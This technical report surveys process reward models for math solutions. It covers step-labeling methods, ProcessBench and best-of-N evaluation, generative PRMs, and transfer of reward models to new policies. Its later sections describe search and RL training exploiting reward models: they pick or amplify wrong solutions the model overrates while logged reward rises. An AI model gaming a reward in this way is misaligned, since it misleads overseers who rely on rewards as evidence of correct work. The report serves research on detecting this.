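ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions written by twelve models to problems from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The tested model has to find the first wrong step in each solution, or recognise that there is none. If a is its accuracy on solutions with a mistake and b its accuracy on solutions without one, its F1 score is 2ab/(a + b). A model that never reports a mistake has b = 100% but a = 0, so it scores 0. The overall score is the average F1 score over the four sets of problems.

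In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues compared PRMs trained on the three kinds of step label. Each PRM also chose among eight solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct to each problem from seven benchmarks. The Math-Shepherd data in the table is an older public collection with Monte Carlo labels.

| Step labels | Examples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
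| Monte Carlo (Qwen team's data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judging model (Qwen team's data) | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

On the Qwen team's own data, PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels were the best at choosing solutions and the worst at finding mistakes. The opposite was true of PRMs trained on human labels, which had less than a third as many examples. None of these PRMs beat the majority vote, which scored 66.2%. Coverage was 74.7%, so the vote missed many problems that had a correct sample.

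The best-of-8 differences are too small to support a ranking. Monte Carlo labels led human labels by a total of 7.0 percentage points across the seven benchmarks, and 4.8 of those points came from Minerva Math. When Gadetsky and colleagues ran best-of-8 with three random seeds and the same policy, one PRM's results on Minerva Math varied by ±2.2 points.

The ProcessBench differences are much larger, and they fit the calculation above. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained with Monte Carlo labels recognised only 41% of the error-free solutions, while the one trained on the same solutions with judge labels recognised 97%. This gap is consistent with Monte Carlo completion often marking sound steps on hard problems as wrong. On the easy problems of GSM8K, where completions from a sound step usually succeed, Monte Carlo labels gave the highest F1 score, 74.0 against 68.2 for human labels.

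The comparison with human labels is less controlled because the solutions differ as well as the labels. The solutions in PRM800K come from a model fine-tuned from GPT-4 and cover only MATH problems, while those with Monte Carlo and judge labels come from Qwen models. The PRM with human labels was therefore not trained on the Qwen policy's own solutions, which might explain its slightly lower best-of-8 accuracy. Its results on olympiad problems are more impressive, however, because it had not trained on any.

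### Consensus filtering and repeated judging

Because Monte Carlo completion and a judge make different mistakes, Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where both methods placed the first error at the same step. This *consensus filtering* kept about 40% of the 860,000 examples. On ProcessBench, the PRM trained on these examples did much better than the one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels and about as well as the one trained on all the judge labels. The three PRMs differed little in best-of-8.

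The judge and the Monte Carlo estimate can agree on a wrong label. Suppose the judge detects 70% of wrong steps, and its errors are independent of the Monte Carlo errors. If the policy recovers from a wrong step 3% of the time, eight completions label the step as wrong with probability 78%, and when the two methods agree, they are right about 89% of the time. If the policy recovers 20% of the time, they are right only 32% of the time when they agree, compared with 70% for the judge alone. Filtering by agreement therefore helps most where the policy rarely recovers from its mistakes.

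In a larger experiment, hard and soft labels gave similar results on the original 3 million examples, but hard labels were clearly better after filtering reduced the set to 1.5 million. Zhang and colleagues argue that a soft label below 1 on a sound step blurs the difference between right and wrong steps, and that eight completions give only a rough estimate of the fraction.

With filtered hard labels, the final 7-billion-parameter PRM reached 67.6% in best-of-8 and beat the majority vote on all seven benchmarks. It scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. The 72-billion-parameter version reached 69.3% in best-of-8 and 78.3 on ProcessBench. Training on the filtered set of 860,000 examples had only matched training on the judge's labels, so much of this improvement probably comes from a larger training set.

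Rahman and colleagues improved the judge instead, by having Qwen3-32B check every solution 16 times and taking a majority vote on each step. To test these labels, they labeled 788 steps by hand without seeing the model's labels. The majority vote matched their labels on 89% of the steps, and a single check matched on 76%. A PRM with 14 billion parameters scored 67.5 on ProcessBench when trained on the majority labels, and 63.9 when trained on labels from single checks.

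Giving the judge the reference answer was less effective than repeating the check. A PRM trained on labels from a judge that had seen the answer scored 66.4, which was 1.1 points lower. Rahman and colleagues explain that the answer influences the judge too much, so it approves flawed steps when the solution's final answer is right and rejects sound steps when the final answer is wrong. The difference is small, but it means that a judge can label steps about as well on problems with no known answer.

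### Is best-of-N a fair test of a PRM?

Most early papers tested process reward models (PRMs) only by best-of-N. Zhang and colleagues consider this biased, partly because it can penalise a PRM for rejecting solutions that reach the right answer through unsound reasoning.

They also found signs that some PRMs had turned into outcome reward models. When a solution's score is the product or minimum of its step scores, the lowest step score largely decides its rank. For four of the open PRMs they examined, including Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B, the last step had the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. The last step usually contains the final answer, so these models' scores depended more on the answer than on the steps before it.

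Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an outcome reward model that gives one score to a whole solution, did almost as well in best-of-8 as the team's PRM of the same size, reaching 68.9% against 69.3%. But the PRM scored about twice as high on ProcessBench, which tests how well a model finds mistakes (78.3 against 38.9). The best-of-8 scores hardly reflect this difference.

Gadetsky and colleagues' results show the same problem more clearly. They had ten PRMs choose among eight solutions per problem from the Qwen team's policy. Each PRM's average accuracy on three benchmarks was between 60.0% and 60.8%, and coverage was 69.1%. Two of the PRMs, RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, had scored 26.6 and 73.5 on ProcessBench in the Qwen team's tests. Gadetsky and colleagues ranked solutions by the last step's score, which may have put PRMs trained on judge or human labels at a disadvantage.

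However, if the purpose of a PRM is to choose right answers, best-of-N measures that directly, and finding the first mistake is only a means to it. ProcessBench also takes its solutions from a fixed set of twelve models, so it can't measure how well an on-policy PRM judges the policy it was trained for. A better test of that would be to have people check the reasoning in the solutions the PRM selects from that policy.

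### Reward models that write a critique

A *generative reward model* keeps its word-prediction layer. Given a problem and a solution, it generates a critique followed by a verdict such as "Yes" or "No".

To train such models, Lee and colleagues had another model, QwQ-32B, write critiques of labelled solutions. They kept a critique only if its verdict agreed with the known label, and then trained the reward model to predict these critiques token by token. A generative outcome reward model needs only a label for the final answer, while a generative PRM needs critiques whose verdicts on the steps are also right. To score a new solution, the model writes M critiques. The score is

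f(x) = (1/M) Σᵢ Pᵢ(Yes) / (Pᵢ(Yes) + Pᵢ(No)),

where Pᵢ(Yes) is the probability of the word "Yes" at the end of critique i. Lee and colleagues used 16 critiques per solution in mathematics, so scoring a solution can take more computing than writing it.

In mathematics, where people had labelled the steps, generative reward models did better than ordinary ones with a scoring layer. Among the models with a scoring layer, process reward models did better than outcome reward models. The order changed on MMLU-Pro, a test with questions from 14 fields, where a Llama model had labelled the steps. Generative outcome reward models did best there, and generative process reward models weren't competitive.

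Lee and colleagues blame noisy step labels and long solutions. If a PRM wrongly rejects a sound step 2% of the time, a correct solution with ten steps has an 82% chance of passing, but one with fifty steps has only a 36% chance. A PRM that stops at the first mistake also gives no credit to a solution that corrects the mistake later. This would also be a problem in mathematics with policies that write long solutions and often revise them.

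Training a generative PRM to explain its verdicts doesn't always improve them. Rahman and colleagues trained one PRM to explain each verdict and another to give only the verdicts. The one with explanations scored 65.7 on ProcessBench, and the one without scored 67.5.

### Learning about steps from final answers

Several methods published in 2026 train a PRM without step labels. On-policy training could then take far fewer resources, because labelling a new policy's samples would require only an answer checker.

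Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, assume that a solution is wrong if and only if at least one of its steps is wrong. Their PRM estimates a probability pₜ that the solution contains an error by step t, and a formula combines these into one probability for the whole solution:

p = Σₜ wₜpₜ, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α).

Training compares p with the label for the final answer. The weights favour the steps with the highest error probabilities, more strongly when α is smaller. For three steps with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, p is 0.87 if α = 0.2 and 0.52 if α = 1. As α approaches 0, p approaches the maximum, 0.9. Using the maximum itself failed because the PRM learned to give a meaningful score only at the last step. The last step alone is enough to predict the final label, so the PRM could do so without learning to score the earlier steps.

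Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, this method scored 40.2 on ProcessBench. The best competing method trained on the same data scored 38.1, and it needed Monte Carlo completions. In best-of-N on MATH-500, the PRM averaged 55.2% across three policies and three values of N, compared with 50.2% for the majority vote. Most of the gain came from the weakest policy, Mistral-7B-Instruct. With 64 samples, the PRM raised that policy's accuracy from 22.8% to 35.4%, but it raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's only from 70.6% to 71.4%.

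These results used α = 1, where no step can have more than 2.7 times the weight of another, so the formula is closer to averaging the steps than to picking out the weakest one. Jia and colleagues chose α by its F1 score on the MATH part of ProcessBench, so human step labels played a small role. Their assumption fails when unsound reasoning leads to a right answer, as it often does on olympiad problems. In another experiment, they labelled a solution as wrong if people had found a wrong step in it, and the method then nearly matched a PRM trained on all the step labels. Much of the remaining gap may therefore come from the final-answer labels rather than the formula.

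Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) achieved far higher scores with a generative PRM in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. Their model reads a solution, reasons about it, labels every step, and predicts whether the final answer is right. It writes several such responses for each solution, and training makes those with a correct prediction more likely. The step labels don't directly affect the reward, but a response that checks the steps carefully is more likely to end in a correct prediction.

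Fan and colleagues raised the ProcessBench score of Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 from 60.3 to 85.2 by training it on 3,200 solutions with final-answer labels. The trained model scored higher than the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter PRM (78.3) and GPT-5.4-Instruct with only a prompt (79.4), but lower than OpenAI's older reasoning model o1-mini (87.9). The written reasoning was essential, since training improved a similar model's score by 13.9 points when it wrote out its reasoning but by only 0.7 when it gave labels alone.

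Training mattered much less for choosing solutions. With eight samples per problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the majority vote scored 67.8% on average and the trained PRM scored 73.3%. The same Qwen3 model scored 72.8% before PRM training, so most of the advantage over the vote came from using a capable reasoning model as the judge. Such a model may partly be solving the problem itself and comparing answers.

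The method can also fail. When Fan and colleagues started from the weaker Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model quickly got better at predicting whether final answers were correct, but its ability to find mistakes peaked early and then declined. It had apparently learned to predict whether an answer was wrong without locating the mistake. Fan and colleagues recommend stopping training when those predictions stop improving and the responses start getting shorter.

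Gadetsky and colleagues use no reference answers either. They place a plus or minus sign after each step and measure the probability that a language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, assigns to these signs. The model's input contains several marked solutions, so the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones. They then train a PRM built from the same model to place the first error where the signs are most probable. The PRM averaged about 48 on ProcessBench, compared with about 37 for the original model judging one solution at a time. In best-of-8, the PRM scored 60.1%, while an otherwise identical PRM trained on human labels scored 60.0%.

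Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, reduce the number of step labels instead of avoiding them. They use 20% of PRM800K and add three solutions with only a final-answer label for every one with step labels. Their PRM predicts two probabilities for each step t: bₜ, that it breaks reasoning that was valid so far, and rₜ, that it repairs an earlier mistake. If vₜ is the probability that the reasoning is valid after step t, then

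vₜ = vₜ₋₁(1 − bₜ) + (1 − vₜ₋₁)rₜ, with v₀ = 1.

If the first step has b = 0.9, validity falls to 0.1. If the second has b = 0.1 and r = 0.8, validity rises to 0.81. The PRM can therefore give a high score to a solution that corrects an earlier error. Since the final validity depends on all the earlier values, the label for the final answer also trains the predictions for earlier steps.

Gan and colleagues trained the same model with each kind of label alone and with both together. The best-of-N figures are averages over six policies and five values of N, from 8 to 128.

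| Labels | Best-of-N accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 72.0% | 58.3 |
| Final answers only | 74.2% | 56.2 |
| Both | 74.4% | 65.8 |

Adding step labels to final-answer labels improved selection by only 0.2 points but error-finding by 9.6. Final-answer labels may be enough for someone who only wants the right answer from a batch of samples, and they are easy to collect again for each new policy. Gan and colleagues didn't test collecting them again, however. Like Jia and colleagues and Gadetsky and colleagues, they trained on existing collections of solutions rather than on fresh samples from the policies whose solutions their PRMs then ranked.

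## Using a reward model trained on another model's solutions

A downloaded reward model has been trained on other models' solutions. It may still work well with a new policy, depending on how often the policy writes kinds of solutions that were rare in the reward model's training data, and on how the reward model scores them.

### Why rare mistakes start to matter

The table gives invented figures for one problem, using the earlier example of a reward model that learned from an old policy prone to mistakes in division and now scores a new policy that mostly misreads problems. The reward model makes an error when it accepts a wrong solution or rejects a correct one.

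| Kind of solution | Share, old policy | Share, new policy | Reward model's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 70% | 5% |
| Bad division | 38% | 2% | 5% |
| Misreading | 2% | 28% | 60% |

The average error is 6.1% on the old policy's solutions and 20.4% on the new policy's, although nobody has changed the reward model.

In general, let q(y) be the probability that the old policy writes solution y, p(y) the probability that the new policy writes it, and e(y) the reward model's error on it. Then

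Σ p(y) e(y) = Σ q(y) · [p(y)/q(y)] · e(y).

The left side is the average error on the new policy's solutions. The right side is an average over the old policy's solutions, with each one's error weighted by p(y)/q(y). In the example, misreadings get a weight of 28/2 = 14, and bad divisions a weight of 2/38, or about 0.05. Misreadings account for 1.2 of the 6.1 points of error on the old policy's solutions and 16.8 of the 20.4 points on the new policy's. Training did little to reduce the reward model's error on misreadings, because they made up only 2% of the examples and hardly affected the average loss.

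The effect on selection can be worse than the average suggests. A solution picked at random from the accepted ones is correct 95% of the time with the old policy and 80% with the new one. The new policy is better on its own (70% against 60%), but worse than the old one after selection with the same reward model.

Most of that damage comes from wrong solutions that the reward model accepts, which lower the precision ceiling. If it rejects some correct solutions, the only effect is that more samples are needed. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* for a reward model that either accepts or rejects each solution. Their result holds only if the reward model accepts at least a few correct solutions. If the new policy always solves a problem by a method that the reward model rejects, more samples won't help.

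Applying the weights to the old labelled solutions rarely predicts the new error well. Of 500 old solutions, only about ten would be misreadings, and those ten would largely determine the estimate. The weight of a whole solution is also a product of ratios, one for each token. If the new policy is 2% more likely to write each token of a 300-token solution, the weight is 1.02³⁰⁰, or about 380. If the old policy never writes a certain kind of solution, its samples contain no information about that kind. Measuring the new error therefore requires labelling samples from the new policy.

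### PaLM 2 and the labels on GPT-4's solutions

In an early report of this problem, Snell and colleagues first tried to train a PRM for PaLM 2 on PRM800K, the human step labels on GPT-4's solutions, but found the data "largely ineffective". Even best-of-N easily exploited the resulting PRM, picking solutions with high scores but wrong answers. They suspected that PaLM 2's solutions differed too much from GPT-4's.

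Hiring people to label PaLM 2's solutions would have been expensive, so the paper used Monte Carlo labels instead. PaLM 2 generated 16 solutions per question, then completed each solution 16 times from every step. The new PRM worked well enough for all the paper's later search experiments.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Snell and colleagues changed the labels along with the solutions, and Monte Carlo labels may be more useful for selection. They give no figures for the first PRM. But the two models' solutions probably differed in more than layout, since Snell and colleagues showed PaLM 2 four of the GPT-4 solutions as examples so that it would write in the same step-by-step format.

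A less noticed experiment in the same paper is more convincing. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2 to revise its earlier attempts at a problem. The PRM trained on the original model's solutions was less effective on the revised ones. An outcome reward model trained on revised solutions did better, even though the PRM had clearly beaten an outcome reward model on the original model's solutions. The reward model trained on revised solutions also had the earlier attempts in its input, but Snell and colleagues found that this helped only slightly.

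The PRM could still be exploited even though it had learned from the policy's own solutions. The team also used it in *beam search*, where the policy writes several candidates for the next step, the PRM scores them, and the policy continues only from the best. On easy problems, accuracy fell as the search got larger. Some searches produced repetitive steps that added nothing, and others produced solutions of only one or two steps. Beam search tends to select whatever the PRM overrates, so the solutions it finds are unlike the policy's ordinary samples. This is also a distribution shift, even though the policy hasn't changed.

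### Search with borrowed PRMs

Liu and colleagues tested seven open PRMs with two main policies, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME problems. They compared best-of-N with beam search and with a variant that runs several separate beam searches to keep the solutions more diverse, using budgets from 4 to 256 solutions per problem. The last column of the table describes how search did on MATH-500 with the Llama policy.

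| PRM | Starting network | Training solutions written by | Search with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Mistral-7B | Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | Poor, even below the majority vote |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | Poor, even below the majority vote |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | deepseek-math-7b-instruct | Poor, even below the majority vote |
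| Skywork-PRM, 1.5B and 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct | Fine-tuned Llama-2, Qwen2-Math | Improves with budget |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B and 72B | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct | Qwen2-Math, Qwen2.5-Math | Improves with budget |

For the Qwen policy, search again worked well with Skywork-PRM-7B and the two Qwen PRMs and poorly with the others. On the AIME problems, coverage rose a lot with the budget, but the accuracy of the chosen answers rose only moderately.

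If a PRM gives worse results than the majority vote, it is better to use the vote, which needs no reward model. Liu and colleagues conclude that PRMs don't generalise easily to new policies and tasks. But by their own definition, all seven PRMs are offline for both policies, including the ones that worked. The Qwen PRMs learned from solutions by Qwen's mathematical models, not by the general Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The experiment therefore compares only offline PRMs. It shows that some transfer badly and others well, but it doesn't measure how much an on-policy PRM would have added.

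Initializing a PRM from the policy didn't help either. The two RLHFlow PRMs started as copies of the Llama model whose solutions they scored, but they didn't improve its results. The Qwen PRMs did, although they came from a different model family.

The poor PRMs usually did less harm in best-of-N than in search. Liu and colleagues explain that a PRM can trap the search in a bad line of reasoning when it picks every step. Beam search uses the PRM to discard unfinished solutions at each step, whereas best-of-N uses it only to compare finished ones. If the PRM has a 5% chance at each step of discarding every sound candidate, a sound one survives ten steps only about 60% of the time. Best-of-N is therefore usually safer than beam search with an unfamiliar PRM.

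The same paper also has evidence that a reward model can guide a much stronger policy. It reports strong results from using a PRM with 7 billion parameters to guide a Qwen policy with 72 billion. This is plausible, since noticing a mistake can be easier than avoiding one. But the PRM came from Qwen's specialised mathematical line and the policy was a general Qwen model, so the two were probably closer in ability than their sizes suggest.

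### A preference for familiar lengths

Of these PRMs, the two from RLHFlow make the cleanest comparison because they started from the same Llama model and learned from solutions by different policies. Solutions in the Mistral data averaged 237 tokens, with 47 tokens per step, while those in the DeepSeek data averaged 333, with 58 per step. When Liu and colleagues ran the same policy with the same budget, the search guided by the PRM trained on DeepSeek's solutions used nearly twice as many tokens as the search guided by the PRM trained on Mistral's.

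A 41% difference in the training data thus accompanied a difference of nearly 100% in use. This makes sense if the PRM slightly prefers steps of a familiar length, because search applies that preference at every step. Liu and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation. They didn't retrain a PRM on shortened solutions, and the two sets of data surely differ in more than length.

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find the smallest multiple of 30 whose digits are all 0 or 2. The search with the Mistral-trained PRM produced an 890-token solution. Although the solution included the condition that the digits add up to 6, it used 220, whose digits add up to 4, multiplied it by 3, and answered 660, which contains a 6. The PRM gave the multiplication a score of 0.87. The search with the DeepSeek-trained PRM tried 200, 220, 2200 and several other numbers, and reached the correct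 answer, 2220, after 2,419 tokens. The final step of each solution scored 0.81, so these scores alone give no reason to prefer either solution.

However, a reward model that leads search to use more tokens doesn't always make it more accurate. Search guided by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B used more tokens than search guided by Skywork-PRM-7B and was about equally accurate. A budget that counts only solutions doesn't capture this difference in token use.

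Length can also distort the scores of finished solutions. Liu and colleagues show two correct solutions to a problem about redistributing gold coins, both of which reach 203 by the same calculation. One divides the work into several short steps, and its last step has 31 tokens and scores 0.68. The other puts most of the calculation into a last step of 283 tokens, which scores 0.12. Many people rank solutions by the score of the last step, and the second solution would then rank below most wrong ones.

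They found such errors, along with low scores for correct steps and high scores for false ones, on both MATH and AIME problems. They call the MATH problems "in-distribution" because the PRMs were trained on problems of that kind. But the solutions came from a policy whose samples the PRMs weren't trained on, so the solutions may not have been in-distribution.

### Moving a reward model to a stronger policy

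In *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one at Qwen, report numerical results for reward models before and after a change of policy. They drew 15 solutions per problem, completed each solution 16 times from every step, and collected about 260,000 solutions from each of two policies, a fine-tuned Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct. All their main reward models started from Llama-3.1-8B.

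Their own method, ER-PRM, is a compromise between hard and soft Monte Carlo labels. If a fraction s of the completions succeed, the label is

(1/η) ln(1 − s + s·e^η).

The ER-PRM label is close to the soft label s when η is close to 0, and it approaches the hard label as η grows. With 4 successes in 16, the soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1, while the ER-PRM label is 0.48 for η = 2 and 0.86 for η = 10.

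The table gives results on MATH-500. The last column is the net share of the policy's single-answer errors that best-of-64 with ER-PRM removed. For example, raising accuracy from 29.4% to 41.3% removes 11.9 of 70.6 percentage points of error.

| Training solutions from | Policy scored | Single answer | Best-of-64 | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Same Mistral model | 29.4% | 41.3% | 17% |
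| Mistral | DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 51.0% | 57.0% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | Same DeepSeek model | 42.8% | 53.5% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B | 66.2% | 70.4% | 12% |

The reward models still helped the new policies, but less. A policy that starts out better has fewer errors to remove, so its gain should be smaller. The last column corrects for this only roughly, because the stronger policy's remaining errors may be on problems where it never produces a right answer. A proper comparison would need each policy's coverage.

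Changing the policy hurt the outcome reward model most. On GSM8K, using it to choose among 64 samples raised the Mistral policy's accuracy from 78.1% to 88.1%. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL already scored 88.2% with a single answer, and choosing with the reward model gave 89.1% with eight samples but only 88.1% with 64. Drawing more samples gave the reward model more chances to choose a wrong solution that it overrated. ER-PRM continued to improve with more samples from DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL and reached 90.7%.

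Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that their reward models may capture only the weaker policy's behaviour. If Mistral always fails to solve the problem from a certain step, that step gets a low label, even if a stronger model could solve it from there. This differs from the fault in the weighting formula, because the label can be wrong for the new policy even when the text is identical. Wrong step labels can't fully explain the poor transfer, however, because the outcome reward model had only final-answer labels and still transferred worst.

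Small gains from extra samples don't prove a distribution shift either, because a weak reward model can also stop helping on solutions from the policy it was trained on. When the same team trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model on the Mistral policy's solutions and used it with that policy, accuracy on MATH-500 stopped rising at 16 samples. With the 8-billion-parameter version, accuracy kept rising up to 64 samples.

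Agrawal and colleagues tried to make a PRM transfer better by changing how it learns. Their method, PRISM, shows the PRM two possible next steps after the same unfinished solution, one correct and one wrong, and minimises

−log σ(r₊ − r₋),

where r₊ and r₋ are the two scores and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores counts. To get enough wrong steps without new labels, they took later steps of the same solution and presented them too early. In a quadratic equation, for instance, the final root is a wrong next step if the solution hasn't derived it yet.

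They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. On PRMBench, a test of step scores, the retrained PRM accepted 47% of wrong steps, down from 69%, but rejected 13% of correct steps, up from 4%. They also compared the original and retrained PRMs on 100 MATH-500 problems, with a Qwen policy and with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which they treat as out-of-distribution. PRISM helped with both policies and, according to the paper, especially with Llama.

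The extra training pairs came from PRM800K, which contains a third model's solutions, so better training on those solutions seems to have improved transfer to Llama without any samples from Llama. But the test used only 100 problems, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. And without a PRM trained on Llama's own solutions for comparison, one can't tell how much of the transfer problem PRISM solved.

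### What else could explain these results

Several other differences between the reward models could produce the same pattern.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the failures may be related to the starting network, since PRMs built on Qwen's mathematical models generalise better than those built on Mistral or Llama. In their table, every PRM that helped started from a Qwen mathematical model, and none that failed did. The starting network therefore explains the pattern at least as well as the source of the solutions does.

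The Qwen PRMs also had better labels and more data. Their training set was larger than Math-Shepherd's and was cleaned by consensus filtering. The size of the reward model matters too. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy in both cases, Liu and colleagues reached 88.0% on MATH-500 using a 7-billion-parameter PRM and 91.0% using a 72-billion-parameter one.

The Qwen team's results on PRM800K, described in the previous section, are the best reason to doubt that a difference between the training solutions and the policy's solutions is always a serious problem. When the reward model was started from a Qwen network and used with a Qwen policy, the labels that had failed for PaLM 2 were almost as useful in best-of-8 as labels on solutions by Qwen models. Perhaps a network that is already good at mathematics needs the labels mainly to learn what the task is, while a weaker one relies more on superficial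 cues that change from policy to policy, but none of these papers tests this explanation.

None of the experiments described here changes only the source of the training solutions. A simple experiment that did so would train two reward models from the same network, with the same problems, number of solutions and labelling method, but one on solutions by policy A and the other on solutions by policy B. Each model would then score solutions from both policies. If the source matters, each model should judge solutions from the policy it was trained on more accurately than the other model does. If one data set is better in general, the model trained on it should have an advantage on both policies' solutions.

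Zhang, Wang and colleagues had two policies and two matching sets of reward models from the same network, but they tested transfer on two other policies and never swapped the reward models between the original two. Their outcome reward models would have been particularly suitable for a swap, because the labels don't depend on which model completes the solution.

I don't think the evidence supports a numerical estimate of how much performance is lost by using an offline reward model. The revision experiment by Snell and colleagues and the outcome reward model's failure on a stronger policy make it likely that the loss is sometimes large. The success of the Qwen PRMs with Llama shows that a good offline reward model can be much better than no reward model.

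### Testing a reward model on one's own policy

Published benchmarks are a reasonable way to shortlist reward models. Among the PRMs that Liu and colleagues tested, those better at finding mistakes also tended to give better results in use. The curve they fitted is logarithmic, so each further gain in finding mistakes improves results by less. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench 2, their 2025 general benchmark for reward models, correlate strongly with best-of-N results. The scores predicted reinforcement learning results less reliably, because a high-scoring reward model could do badly if it came from a different model family than the policy. Like ProcessBench, RewardBench 2 can't show how a reward model will handle a new policy's particular mistakes.

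Testing this takes an afternoon of computing. The test needs 100 to 200 problems with known answers, similar to those the policy will face and preferably absent from the reward model's training data. Sampling 16 solutions to each of 150 problems gives 2,400, which an answer checker labels and the reward model scores. Reading a few dozen of the accepted solutions is also useful, especially on hard problems, where many right answers come from unsound reasoning.

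The most informative measure is how well the reward model ranks solutions to the same problem. For each problem with both right and wrong samples, the measure is the share of all right-wrong pairs in which the right solution scores higher, with ties counting half. This share is then averaged over problems, and random scoring would give an average of 50%.

Pooling the samples from all the problems would overstate how well the reward model chooses among solutions to the same problem. Suppose an easy problem has nine right samples and one wrong one, all with a score of 0.9, and a hard problem has one right sample and nine wrong ones, all with a score of 0.2. If every right sample is compared with every wrong one, and a tie counts as half a win, the result is 90% for the pooled samples but 50% within each problem, where every pair is a tie. The scores separate the easy problem from the hard one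 but don't help choose a solution to either.

A reward model can rank most pairs of solutions correctly and still give the highest score to a wrong one. Among the six solutions to the Jeff and Brad problem at the start of this report, the right solution has the higher score in six of the eight pairs (75%), but best-of-N still picks the wrong answer, 400. One should therefore also run the intended selection method, with the intended number of samples, and compare its accuracy with that of the majority vote on the same samples.

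Best-of-N and the vote should be compared problem by problem. If, out of 200 problems, only best-of-N is right on 18 and only the vote is right on 8, the difference is 10 problems, or 5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.5 points. That is fairly good evidence for the reward model. With 100 problems and the same proportions, the standard error would be about 3.6 points, and the result could easily be due to chance. A test of this size will detect a reward model that is clearly worse than the vote, but it can't rank two good ones.

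Two further checks take almost no effort. One is to see whether, among correct solutions to the same problem, longer ones get systematically higher or lower scores. The other is to read the highest-scoring wrong solutions. If most of them contain the same kind of mistake, best-of-N will select solutions with that mistake more often as N grows.

If the reward model ranks well and beats the vote, one can use it as it is. If it ranks well but its scores are too high or too low, it may be enough to recalibrate it by using the labelled samples to fit an increasing curve that turns each score into the observed chance of being correct. As with balanced training data, this can change the result of a weighted vote but not of best-of-N. Suppose three samples with the answer 100 score 0.6 each and one with the answer 80 scores 0.9. The weighted vote goes to 100, by 1.8 to 0.9. If solutions scoring near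 0.6 are correct 10% of the time and those scoring near 0.9 are correct 80% of the time, the weighted vote after recalibration goes to 80, by 0.8 to 0.3.

If the ranking is poor, recalibrating won't fix it, and the options are to use the plain majority vote or train a new reward model on the policy's own solutions. An outcome reward model takes less compute to try than a PRM. With the settings that Snell and colleagues used, a PRM needs 16 solutions per question and 16 completions from every step, or 1,280 completions per question if solutions have five steps. An outcome reward model needs only the 16 solutions and an answer checker. Snell and colleagues also chose an outcome reward model for their revision model, because step labels took too much compute. The new reward model then has to pass the same test on problems it wasn't trained on.

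## Keeping the reward model accurate while the policy is trained

A reward model can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where every update changes the policy's solutions a little. Its scores for the policy's samples may be accurate before training but inaccurate a few hundred updates later.

Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the policy writes a group of G solutions, and solution i receives a reward rᵢ. Its *advantage* is

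Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Training makes a solution's tokens more likely if the solution's advantage is positive and less likely if the advantage is negative. The table shows this for the six invented solutions to the Jeff and Brad problem, whose correct answer is 80.

| Final answer | Reward model's score | Advantage from the score | Advantage from an answer checker |
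|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.90 | +1.03 | +1.41 |
| 80 | 0.80 | +0.69 | +1.41 |
| 100 | 0.40 | −0.64 | −0.71 |
| 100 | 0.30 | −0.97 | −0.71 |
| 100 | 0.20 | −1.30 | −0.71 |
| 400 | 0.95 | +1.19 | −0.71 |

When the reward model scores the solutions, the wrong one ending in 400 gets the largest advantage. Suppose 1% of the policy's solutions contain this kind of mistake, and each update raises the odds of it by 5%. After 100 updates, 57% of the solutions will contain it. Best-of-N can pick such a solution only if the policy writes one, but training makes the policy write more of them. The solutions the reward model overrates most become common fastest, even if they were too rare in its training data for it to learn to reject them.

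In the training logs, the average reward then rises while the share of correct answers stays flat or falls. The reward alone isn't enough to detect this, because it also rises when the policy improves. Detecting it requires running an answer checker on the same samples, even if the results aren't used in training.

### Appended problems and extra steps

Rahman and colleagues used their generative reward models to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,000 problems, with 16 solutions per problem. The reward was the reward model's final verdict, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The reward models stayed fixed during this training. They had learned from solutions by Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, so they were offline for this policy from the start.

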